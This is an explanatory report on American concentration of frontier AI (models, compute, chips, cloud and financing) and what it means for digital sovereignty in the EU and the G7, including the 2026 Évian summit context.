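# American dominance of frontier AI and digital sovereignty in Europe and the G7

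## What are frontier AI and digital sovereignty, and why does the G7 matter?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence available at a given time. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of it, and governments, hospitals and businesses in Europe, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom are their customers. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to decide for itself who supplies the digital technology it relies on, how people use it and under what rules. American dominance of frontier AI came into conflict with other countries' digital sovereignty in June 2026, when the US government cut foreign access to two American models. That month, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies that includes the United States, met at Évian in France.

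### How companies make and run a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code and answer science questions, while a narrow system might only play chess or rank search results. The EU AI Act's legal category of general-purpose AI models includes frontier models and many weaker ones. A model can lose its frontier status when a competitor releases a better one, so a country that wants a frontier model of its own has to keep building new ones.

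A model is also different from the product people see. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

An AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these weights by training the model. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and by rewarding good answers, which takes less computing power but a great deal of human labour. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading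 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks a question. Each answer costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, but questions arrive constantly, and newer "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more computing power per question. Training and inference both rely on computing power, usually called compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

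A country that could never afford to train a frontier model can still run one if it has enough chips and a copy of the weights. The developer decides whether to provide that copy. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. (Open source is a stricter term, which usually covers the code and training data as well.) Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, which appeals to governments that fear losing access. This worries safety researchers, because users can also remove the safeguards more easily.

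### The AI stack

An AI service depends on several layers of supply, together called the AI stack. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, gave a convenient list of five layers at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2026, which appears in Nvidia's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*.

| Layer | What it supplies | A leading company | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
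| Energy | Electricity for data centres | EDF | France |
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Nvidia | United States |
| Cloud and data centres | Computing power and storage for rent | Amazon | United States |
| Models | The trained models | Anthropic | United States |
| Applications | The products that people use | OpenAI, with ChatGPT | United States |

Energy is the exception. Data centres draw power from the local grid, so the leading companies are national. State-owned EDF, for example, leads in France but not worldwide.

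The chips row simplifies a longer supply chain. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced of them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law at HEC Paris, told IEP Bocconi, a policy institute in Milan, that chips are largely a US-Taiwanese business in which ASML gives Europe an advantage worth preserving.

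Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the main hyperscalers, or very large cloud companies. They received 67% of the world's enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*.

### Three senses of digital sovereignty

European governments' official texts on digital sovereignty differ. All EU member states adopted the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* in November 2025. They use the term to mean the ability to act autonomously and choose their own solutions, and they reject self-sufficiency as "neither realistic nor desirable". Austria proposed the declaration because, according to its note to telecoms ministers (Council of the EU, *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, 2025), Europe risks restrictions in times of crisis if it cannot act independently.

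The French and German governments go further in their *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), which includes in sovereignty the capacity to develop digital technologies, including hardware, as well as to use and control them. Neither text is legally binding. A critique on Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law forum, objected that the declaration omits the legal meaning of sovereignty, the ultimate authority to impose and enforce law.

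The word "sovereignty" covers three questions, and separating them clears up much of the confusion. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), a set of criteria for judging cloud suppliers, treats them as separate objectives, alongside five others such as supply chain and environmental sustainability.

To assess legal sovereignty, the Commission looks at which country's legal system governs the supplier and whether a foreign authority could force it to hand over data. It names the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. Operational sovereignty concerns whether European staff could keep the service running without the foreign vendor, whether they have the documentation and source code, and whether the customer could move to another supplier.

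Technological sovereignty concerns who can build the technology. The Commission's criteria for it are milder than the term suggests. They mostly reward open standards, open licences and the freedom to inspect and modify software, and European independence in processors is one factor among several. *European Technology Sovereignty Declaration for open, competitive and resilient digital infrastructure*, a letter published by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, uses a definition closer to the plain meaning, that Europe should be able to design and build the systems it depends on.

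A hypothetical case shows how the three can differ. A hospital in Lyon uses an American company's model to summarise patient records, and the model runs in a Frankfurt data centre owned by an American cloud company. The records have fairly good legal protection, because EU data protection law covers them in both cities and patients can complain to a regulator that can impose fines. However, US authorities can use the CLOUD Act to demand the data from the American companies that handle it. This is why the French and German governments want to consider where a supplier's parent company is headquartered, as well as where the servers are. They want the headquarters to be in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner country.

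The hospital has almost no operational control. Neither it nor anyone else in France holds the model's weights. If the developer withdraws the model, or the US government orders it to, the summaries stop, even though the servers remain in Germany and under German law. A French court might award damages months later, but it could not restore the service.

Suppose the hospital then switches to an American open-weight model and pays a French firm to run it on machines in the basement. Nobody abroad can now turn it off, and the CLOUD Act no longer applies. But France still lacks technological sovereignty, because having a copy of the model doesn't give it the ability to make the next version. The copy will fall behind as the frontier moves, and the machines contain American-designed chips that will one day need replacing. If the hospital instead ran a model from Mistral, a French developer, on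 an American cloud, France would have the developer, but an American company would control the machines.

The European Commission grades a supplier on each sovereignty objective from SEAL-0, where parties outside the EU have exclusive control, to SEAL-4, where control is entirely European and no critical foreign dependency remains. It sets a minimum grade for every objective and rejects any bid that misses one. It also calculates an overall score in which each objective has a fixed weight, such as 20% for supply chain, 15% for operational sovereignty and 10% for legal sovereignty. A bid with zero for operational sovereignty and full marks everywhere else would still score 85%, so the minimum grades are needed to prevent strong scores elsewhere from making up for a serious weakness in one objective. The Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) reports that it used both measures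 to award a €180 million cloud contract to four suppliers in April 2026.

The French and German governments are less strict and let strengths in one dimension compensate for deficits in another, depending on the context. That may be sensible for an office calendar, but it is hard to see how good data protection would compensate the hospital for a service that can disappear.

### What the G7 can and cannot do

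The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), it began with a summit of six countries at Rambouillet in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia took part from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it over Crimea. The presidency rotates every year, and the country that holds it hosts the summit, runs the preparatory meetings and decides which outsiders to invite. Leaders' personal advisers, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts beforehand.

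The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent the European Union at every G7 summit. The EU is not one of the seven members and never holds the G7 presidency because it is a bloc of 27 countries, not a single nation (Malay Mail, 2026). One practical reason it attends is that France, Germany and Italy have handed trade policy and much of their market regulation to the EU, so they cannot make promises in those areas on their own. The other 24 member states have no seat, and the two presidents are their only regular representatives at the summits.

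The G7 cannot make binding law. It has no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and, in the French ministry's words, "no legal existence". Its leaders make political commitments, which carry some force because they make them personally and in public, but these take effect only if governments act on them at home or carry them into another body. The 2021 agreement on international taxation, for example, came through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2024, the G7 agreed on a voluntary mechanism to certify companies that apply its code of conduct for AI developers, which came out of talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process.

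Even so, the G7 is one of the few regular meetings between the American president and the leaders of countries that are among the largest customers for American AI. China, the other major AI power, is not a member. France sets the agenda as G7 president in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027.

### Who does what in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces many of them. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, and its competition department can act against dominant technology companies. The Commission's proposals go to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit. Each can amend a proposal, and both must approve the same text before it becomes law. The Council normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at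 least 65% of the EU's population, so France and Germany can promote a proposal together but need other governments to help pass it. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, must go through this process.

The European Council is a separate institution, despite its similar name. It brings together the heads of state or government, who set the EU's general direction but do not legislate.

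EU member states keep many powers. Defence and national security are their sole responsibility under Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty, so the French and German governments exclude both from their joint paper. Most public money is also in national budgets, and a French hospital chooses its own software within EU procurement rules. Member states can also act separately abroad. Alemanno points out that some have signed up to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, though the Union has not. EU rules and procedures do not bind the governments of Britain, Canada or Japan, which have to legislate for themselves.

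### Shared asset or vulnerability

G7 governments disagree about what American leadership in AI means for the other members. One view is that it is an asset allied democracies share. American companies have paid for models that others can rent at a small part of the cost, and a weaker American position would leave more of the world using Chinese technology. Washington's promotion of an "American AI technology stack" abroad, often with public financing, fits this view. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift Over AI* (Scott, 2026) describes the aim as getting other countries to build on American infrastructure instead of Chinese. The other view is that American suppliers can also withhold access, and that the allies have made themselves vulnerable to companies that may put the White House's wishes ahead of theirs. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued in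 June 2026 that it was too risky for Europe to "depend on others for the technologies that keep our hospitals running".

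## How concentrated is frontier AI in American companies?

American companies have built every model that reached the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and chips. Chinese developers come second, an average of seven months behind, and European ones have very little presence. The size of the American lead depends on whether one counts models, compares their abilities or adds up the computing power behind them.

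### Counting models

In a strategy report in late 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, cited a count of 59 American models, 35 Chinese and two European (including any from the United Kingdom), according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports that the count covers only 2025.

Snabe probably drew on Epoch's database of notable models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, used a copy of that database from 12 February 2026 and found 50 American models, 30 Chinese and two European for the same year. The proportions are almost identical to Snabe's, and Epoch keeps adding older models to its list, which would explain Snabe's higher totals.

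Epoch's staff choose these models by hand. A model can qualify because it advanced the state of the art, because researchers cite it heavily or because it has historical significance. This is a reasonable guide to where influential work happens, but a weaker guide to who is at the frontier. The University of Illinois and Hong Kong Polytechnic University both appear in the 2025 list, and neither competes with OpenAI. These were the largest contributors:

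| Developer | Home country | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 19 |
| Google, including DeepMind | United States | 12 |
| Alibaba | China | 11 |
| Anthropic | United States | 7 |
| xAI | United States | 5 |
| DeepSeek | China | 4 |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | 4 |
| Tsinghua University | China | 4 |

The four American companies in the table released 43 of the country's 50 notable models. Chinese output is spread over more developers, and Alibaba, the largest, accounts for about a third of it. South Korea had five models, more than all of Europe. France, Britain and Canada had one each.

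Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, rather than those judged important, and assigns each to the country of its main developer. But training at that threshold costs only hundreds of thousands of dollars, roughly a thousandth of the cost of a leading system, so many models on this list are also far from the frontier.

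A stricter count hardly changes Europe's position. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, the economics columnist Soumaya Keynes counts one European model among the top 64 large language models, or 1.6%, compared with two out of Snabe's 96, or 2.1%. That model is probably Mistral's. A report by the investor Prosus and the data company Dealroom describes Mistral as the only European company with significant releases, according to The Decoder's *Europe's AI paradox is record adoption that funds foreign ecosystems*. Keynes does see the AI boom in other European economic data, and her figure only covers who makes the models.

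### Who has the best model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a better measure of the frontier. Companies test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A score of 150 means nothing on its own, so Epoch AI also fits a curve for each benchmark that shows what result to expect from a model with a given ECI.

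The lead used to last longer. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was first for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In Epoch AI's records, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it with 144.6 on 31 March 2025. OpenAI took the record back just over two weeks later, on 16 April, when o3 scored 147.1.

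Anthropic had the top American model in March 2026 on the measure used in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Three American companies, including Anthropic, have recently held first place on at least one measure. xAI and Meta also train large general-purpose models, so a generous count puts five American companies at or near the front.

Google DeepMind, one of the three leading developers, is partly British. It has its headquarters in London, and the table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the United Kingdom first in its country column for DeepMind, although Epoch AI treats DeepMind's models as American when it compares the United States with China. If all 12 of Google's notable models from 2025 were counted as British, the American total would fall to 38 and Europe's could rise to 14. That is the extreme case, since Google's teams in the United States also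 work on its models.

Whether DeepMind counts as British should depend on the question being asked. Britain benefits from having its researchers, who could start companies there or work for the government, and a count of American models doesn't show this. But DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company, which decides who can use Gemini and has to follow orders from the US government, so Gemini is an American model for a British hospital that wants to know whether it could lose access.

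### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures are imprecise because companies release models intermittently and two models rarely have exactly the same score.

Suppose a Chinese company had released a model with an ECI of 140 on 17 March 2025. It would have beaten OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.6 six months earlier, but not o1, which scored 142.7 three months earlier. The lag would be six months measured from o1-mini, three months measured from o1, and a little over four months using a straight line between their scores. The Substack writer scaling01 sets out these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models. That seems right for the general trend, though customers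 today can only choose among models that exist.

Open-weight models have been closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Many of the strongest are Chinese, such as GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. An open model that is four months behind may therefore need more than four months to match today's best closed model.

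Stanford's researchers describe a much closer race. They found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and that Anthropic's lead in March 2026 was just 2.7%. This conflicts with Epoch's finding that China has never been less than four months behind, though the two groups use different measures. A small percentage gap can also be a large difference in practice. An 8-point gap is only about 5% of an ECI score in the 150s, but it separates two generations of OpenAI's models. I would give more weight to the lag in months, since it at least has the same meaning on every scale.

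Neither measure can include models that a company has built but not released for testing. If American companies hold back more of their best work than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger than the published one.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who designs them

Computing power is more concentrated than models. An estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and chip production data, puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is also growing, from 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's figures.

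*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, used a different method and reached a similar result. It compiled a dataset of large AI computing clusters and found that about 75% of their total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI noted that year that Germany, Japan and France, which used to be among the leaders in traditional supercomputing, now have marginal roles.

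China's share is the least certain of these numbers. It received 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to Banyan Hill, but under 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. Measured by electricity, its share is about 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch's ownership data. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025, and its middle figure would be about a third of all China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses two separate methods to reach a total of around 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but claims to be right only within an order of magnitude. That total would be about a sixth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world, and far less than the United States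 has.

Snabe estimates that Europe has under 5% of the world's AI compute. Europe has about 16% of the world's data centres, according to The Decoder, but most data centres store files and run ordinary software, and have few of the specialised chips that AI needs. Snabe puts Europe's AI capacity at 1 to 2 gigawatts, as Al Bayan reports, while two American sites together would reach 2.4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 29.6 gigawatts, so Europe's share by electricity would be between 3% and 7%, which is consistent with Snabe's estimate.

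These figures count chips by location, and a chip in Europe can belong to an American company. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This is close to the 72% located in the United States, but they aren't all the same chips, because American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. European companies must own less compute than is located in Europe. It isn't clear how much less, because Epoch AI doesn't yet break its ownership figures down by location.

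Chip design is even more concentrated. University of Oxford researchers found that over 95% of the world's AI accelerators (specialised AI chips) come from American companies, according to Mreža, a Croatian technology magazine. Only 33 countries have cloud data centres with these chips, and only 24 have the kind relevant to training advanced models. The United States and China are the only countries whose own companies supply the accelerators.

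The Frankfurt data centre that served the hypothetical hospital in Lyon is therefore in Europe but American-owned, and its chips were almost certainly designed by an American company. If a French company bought the building, the owner would change but the chip designer would not. The host country can inspect the site, the owner can cut off a customer, and the chip designer's government can restrict further chip deliveries.

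OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller American cloud company, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The leading developers together use a minority of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI expects their share to grow. The rest runs advertising systems, search, other companies' models and similar services. A country's total compute is therefore a poor guide to whether it could train a frontier model. A European developer would need control of a large amount of compute, but Europe's small total is divided among many users.

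### Is it a duopoly with China?

The United States and China are close to a duopoly in training large models. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. He splits models with developers in several countries equally among those countries, so joint projects don't inflate either country's share.

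The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and China is still far from replacing American chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's reached 28%, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). But those are shares of the number of chips sold in China alone. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

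China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to the same institute. Chinese developers are much closer to American ones in capability than in sales or computing power, partly because they give away many of their best models.

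## Why did frontier AI concentrate in the United States?

A frontier model costs a lot to train and very little each time it is used, which favours developers with many customers and leaves room for only a few. Most of those few are American, and the best explanation is that American companies could spend billions of dollars on training years before the models earned much money. A large home market, immigration and quicker access to electricity also helped, though probably less.

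### Why large developers have lower costs

A developer pays a fixed cost, F, for the chips, data and staff to train a model, whether the model then performs one task or a billion. The developer also pays a variable cost, c, for each task, mostly for computing power. If the model performs Q tasks, the average cost per task is F/Q + c.

Suppose the fixed cost F is $5 billion and the cost per task c is $0.20. A firm that serves 10 billion tasks has to recover $0.50 of the fixed cost on each one, so its average cost is $0.70. A firm that serves 100 million tasks with an equally good model has to recover $50 on each, so its average cost is $50.20.

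| Tasks served | Fixed cost per task | Variable cost per task | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $50.00 | $0.20 | $50.20 |
| 1 billion | $5.00 | $0.20 | $5.20 |
| 10 billion | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.70 |
| 100 billion | $0.05 | $0.20 | $0.25 |

The numbers are invented, but smaller firms do face this problem. Nobody will pay $50.20 for something that costs $0.70 elsewhere. The smaller firm could match its rival's price if a government covered the other $49.50 per task, but that would total $4.95 billion, almost the whole cost of training, and the firm would need similar help with its next model.

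The advantage of size shrinks when each task costs more to run. If c were $5, the two firms' average costs would be $5.50 and $55, a tenfold gap instead of a 72-fold one. Newer models use more computing power per task. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its Muse model is "very compute-intensive to run" (Fitzgerald, 2026), though it expects to make the model more than ten times as efficient within a year.

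*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), the first version of the standard analysis of this market, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. If five firms each train a $5 billion model, they spend $25 billion on much the same thing. A single firm would avoid this duplication, but it would have no competitors to keep its prices down. OpenAI looked like a candidate at the time because GPT-4 had no close rival.

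A year later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the variable cost. In the example above, that price would be $0.20, and every firm would lose its entire $5 billion however many customers it had.

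Few firms can afford to compete on those terms. Those that do need patient investors, because they are betting that they will earn the money back later, for example after rivals drop out. A market can therefore be fiercely competitive even with very few firms in it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power, since efficient firms can also win a large share. American developers' low prices in 2024 are an example. However, the number of suppliers still matters to a government worried about losing access, even when prices are low.

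### Costs that rise every year

Developers keep spending more because of scaling laws, which are consistent patterns in how a model's performance improves with the computing power used to train it. Before buying the chips, a company can roughly estimate how much better a larger model will be. Korinek and Vipra argue that this makes investment less uncertain, although companies still can't use scaling laws to predict how much customers will pay for the improvement.

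Leading laboratories increased the compute they used for training by a factor of about 4.1 a year over 15 years, according to Korinek and Vipra. Spending grew more slowly because chips became cheaper. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. The estimate covers energy and a share of the chips' price, spread over their useful life.

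Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in compute to train in 2023. If costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, a comparable model in 2026 would cost about $1.8 billion. This extrapolation leaves out the cost of staff and of the trial runs that developers need before the final one.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading computing clusters doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, used 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. This shift hurt Europe in particular, because its strength had been in publicly funded supercomputers.

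The big American cloud companies and Meta now spend on a scale that no public programme matches. Fitzgerald tracks what four of them tell investors about their capital spending, which is money for long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers:

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
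| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The October total is nearly three times what the companies spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The credit rating agency Moody's expects spending by these companies plus Oracle and CoreWeave to pass $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.

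These totals overstate spending on frontier models. Amazon also builds warehouses, and only about 65% of its third-quarter spending went to its cloud division. Much of the new AI capacity will also go to other uses, as it does today. Still, a company that builds this much for several purposes can give its AI researchers a large cluster without needing one model's sales to justify the entire cost.

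### Where the money comes from

American start-ups had far more venture capital. *The future of European competitiveness*, Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission, found that EU venture funds raised 5% of the world total and American funds 52%. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index.

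xAI is the clearest example of what this money can do. Musk founded it in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three in a popular comparison based on users' votes. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the frontier is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI and listed on the stock exchange in June 2026. It planned $88.1 billion of investment for that year and $278 billion for 2027, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

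The established companies had an even better source of money, the profits from search, advertising, software and online shopping, which let them invest before AI had many paying customers. But most of that surplus is now gone. Fitzgerald found that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) fell from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion in a year. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle and finds that only Microsoft covered its latest quarter's capital spending with cash from its operations.

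The rest increasingly comes from borrowing. Bond sales by the same five companies rose from about $108 billion in 2025 to $277 billion by 11 November 2026, according to the rating agency Fitch's figures in *KI-Anleihen*, an article on a German investor website. In early November, Meta borrowed €9 billion and Alphabet €6 billion in euros, probably in large part from European investors. Europe has savings that could pay for AI, but few technology companies large enough to borrow them on this scale.

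Relying on capital markets also makes the American lead more fragile than the spending totals suggest. Investors demanded about 0.9 percentage points more interest on a long-dated Meta bond in November than on a comparable one in April. In a Bank of America survey that month, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a spending cut within six months. But if American companies cut back, European developers would probably find it harder to raise money too.

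### Cloud companies and AI laboratories

Independent laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic started without search or advertising profits, so they sought investment from companies that had them. A cloud company invests in a laboratory, the laboratory agrees to rent much of its compute from it, and part of the investment comes back as revenue. The cloud company also owns a share of the laboratory and can sell the laboratory's models to other customers.

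Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, required the laboratories to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, and had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models.

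Critics say this gives investors control without a takeover. In an interview, Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), Cecilia Rikap, who wrote a book about Amazon, Microsoft and Google, argues that the three companies direct a large number of start-ups through venture money and the cloud. Her argument is strongest where the investor hires the start-up's staff. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. The deal drew the attention of competition authorities because it resembled an acquisition. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai.

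It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well. Anthropic has both Amazon and Google as investors and suppliers, and can play them off against each other. OpenAI was strong enough in October 2024 to ask its own investors, including Nvidia, not to fund its rivals. The laboratories depend on the cloud companies as a group more than on any one of them.

Europe has no cloud company that could play this role, so its best-known laboratory, Mistral, also accepted American money. Its investors in 2024 included Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce and IBM, along with South Korea's Samsung.

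### Customers, researchers and electricity

American developers sell into a large market with one main language and many big corporate customers. In a mid-2026 PYMNTS survey of 180 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 73% expected to raise their AI budget and none planned to cut it. European developers face 27 national markets with different languages and rules. These differences probably matter less for AI models than for most products, because a developer can sell access over the internet from anywhere, and the same model can write in all the main European languages.

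Revenue then helps to pay for the next round of compute. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48%. Capital spending has outgrown the cash coming in at most of these companies, so the revenue helps mainly by persuading investors to lend more. Some of it comes from European customers of American models.

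Without immigration, American laboratories would have had a much smaller pool of researchers to hire from. Among the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, which analyzed papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Researchers also move to where the computers are. Korinek and Vipra note that researchers prefer employers with enough compute for cutting-edge work, so a country without it will lose people even if it trains them well. Europe has kept more of its researchers than its list of models would suggest. Mistral's three founders all worked in Paris for Google DeepMind or Meta before starting the company in 2023.

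Companies in the EU pay two to three times as much for electricity as those in the United States, according to Draghi, but this raises the cost of training much less because hardware costs far more than electricity. Running a 300-megawatt cluster like Colossus for a year takes about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $210 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and $525 million at 20 cents. If the $7 billion of hardware lasts four years, it costs $1.75 billion a year, so the higher electricity price would raise the combined bill by about 16%.

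Delays in connecting to the grid are a bigger problem, because a developer that waits ten years for electricity misses many generations of models. According to Key4biz, a new data centre can wait years for a connection in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. Several American projects are trying to avoid the queue by generating their own power.

### Did regulation hold Europe back?

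Many politicians and executives blame European rules for the gap, most often citing Draghi's report. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and warned that limits on storing and processing data make it harder to assemble large training datasets. But he gave at least as much weight to Europe's fragmented market, weak financing and expensive energy.

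In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford attributes Europe's weakness in technology less to regulation than to the lack of a true digital single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract talent from abroad. On her account, the EU could repeal its digital laws and still have the same problem.

The timing of the AI Act supports Bradford's argument. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, almost a year after OpenAI released GPT-3. It entered into force in August 2024, after American developers had released GPT-4 and several rivals to it. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. A law can discourage investment before it takes effect, because investors expect it, but the Act could not have caused a gap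 that already existed.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is a more plausible cause because it has applied since May 2018. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) found that it led firms in the EU to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing than comparable American firms. That is a substantial effect on the wider digital economy, but it is harder to connect to frontier models, which developers mostly trained on text from the public internet. American companies must also follow the same law when they serve European users. The main disadvantage for a European start-up is that it must comply from its first customer, while an American one can grow at home first.

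By the time the GDPR applied, Europe already lacked the kind of company that would later pay for frontier models. Amazon had launched its cloud business in 2006, and in 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a British company and one of the best AI laboratories in the world.

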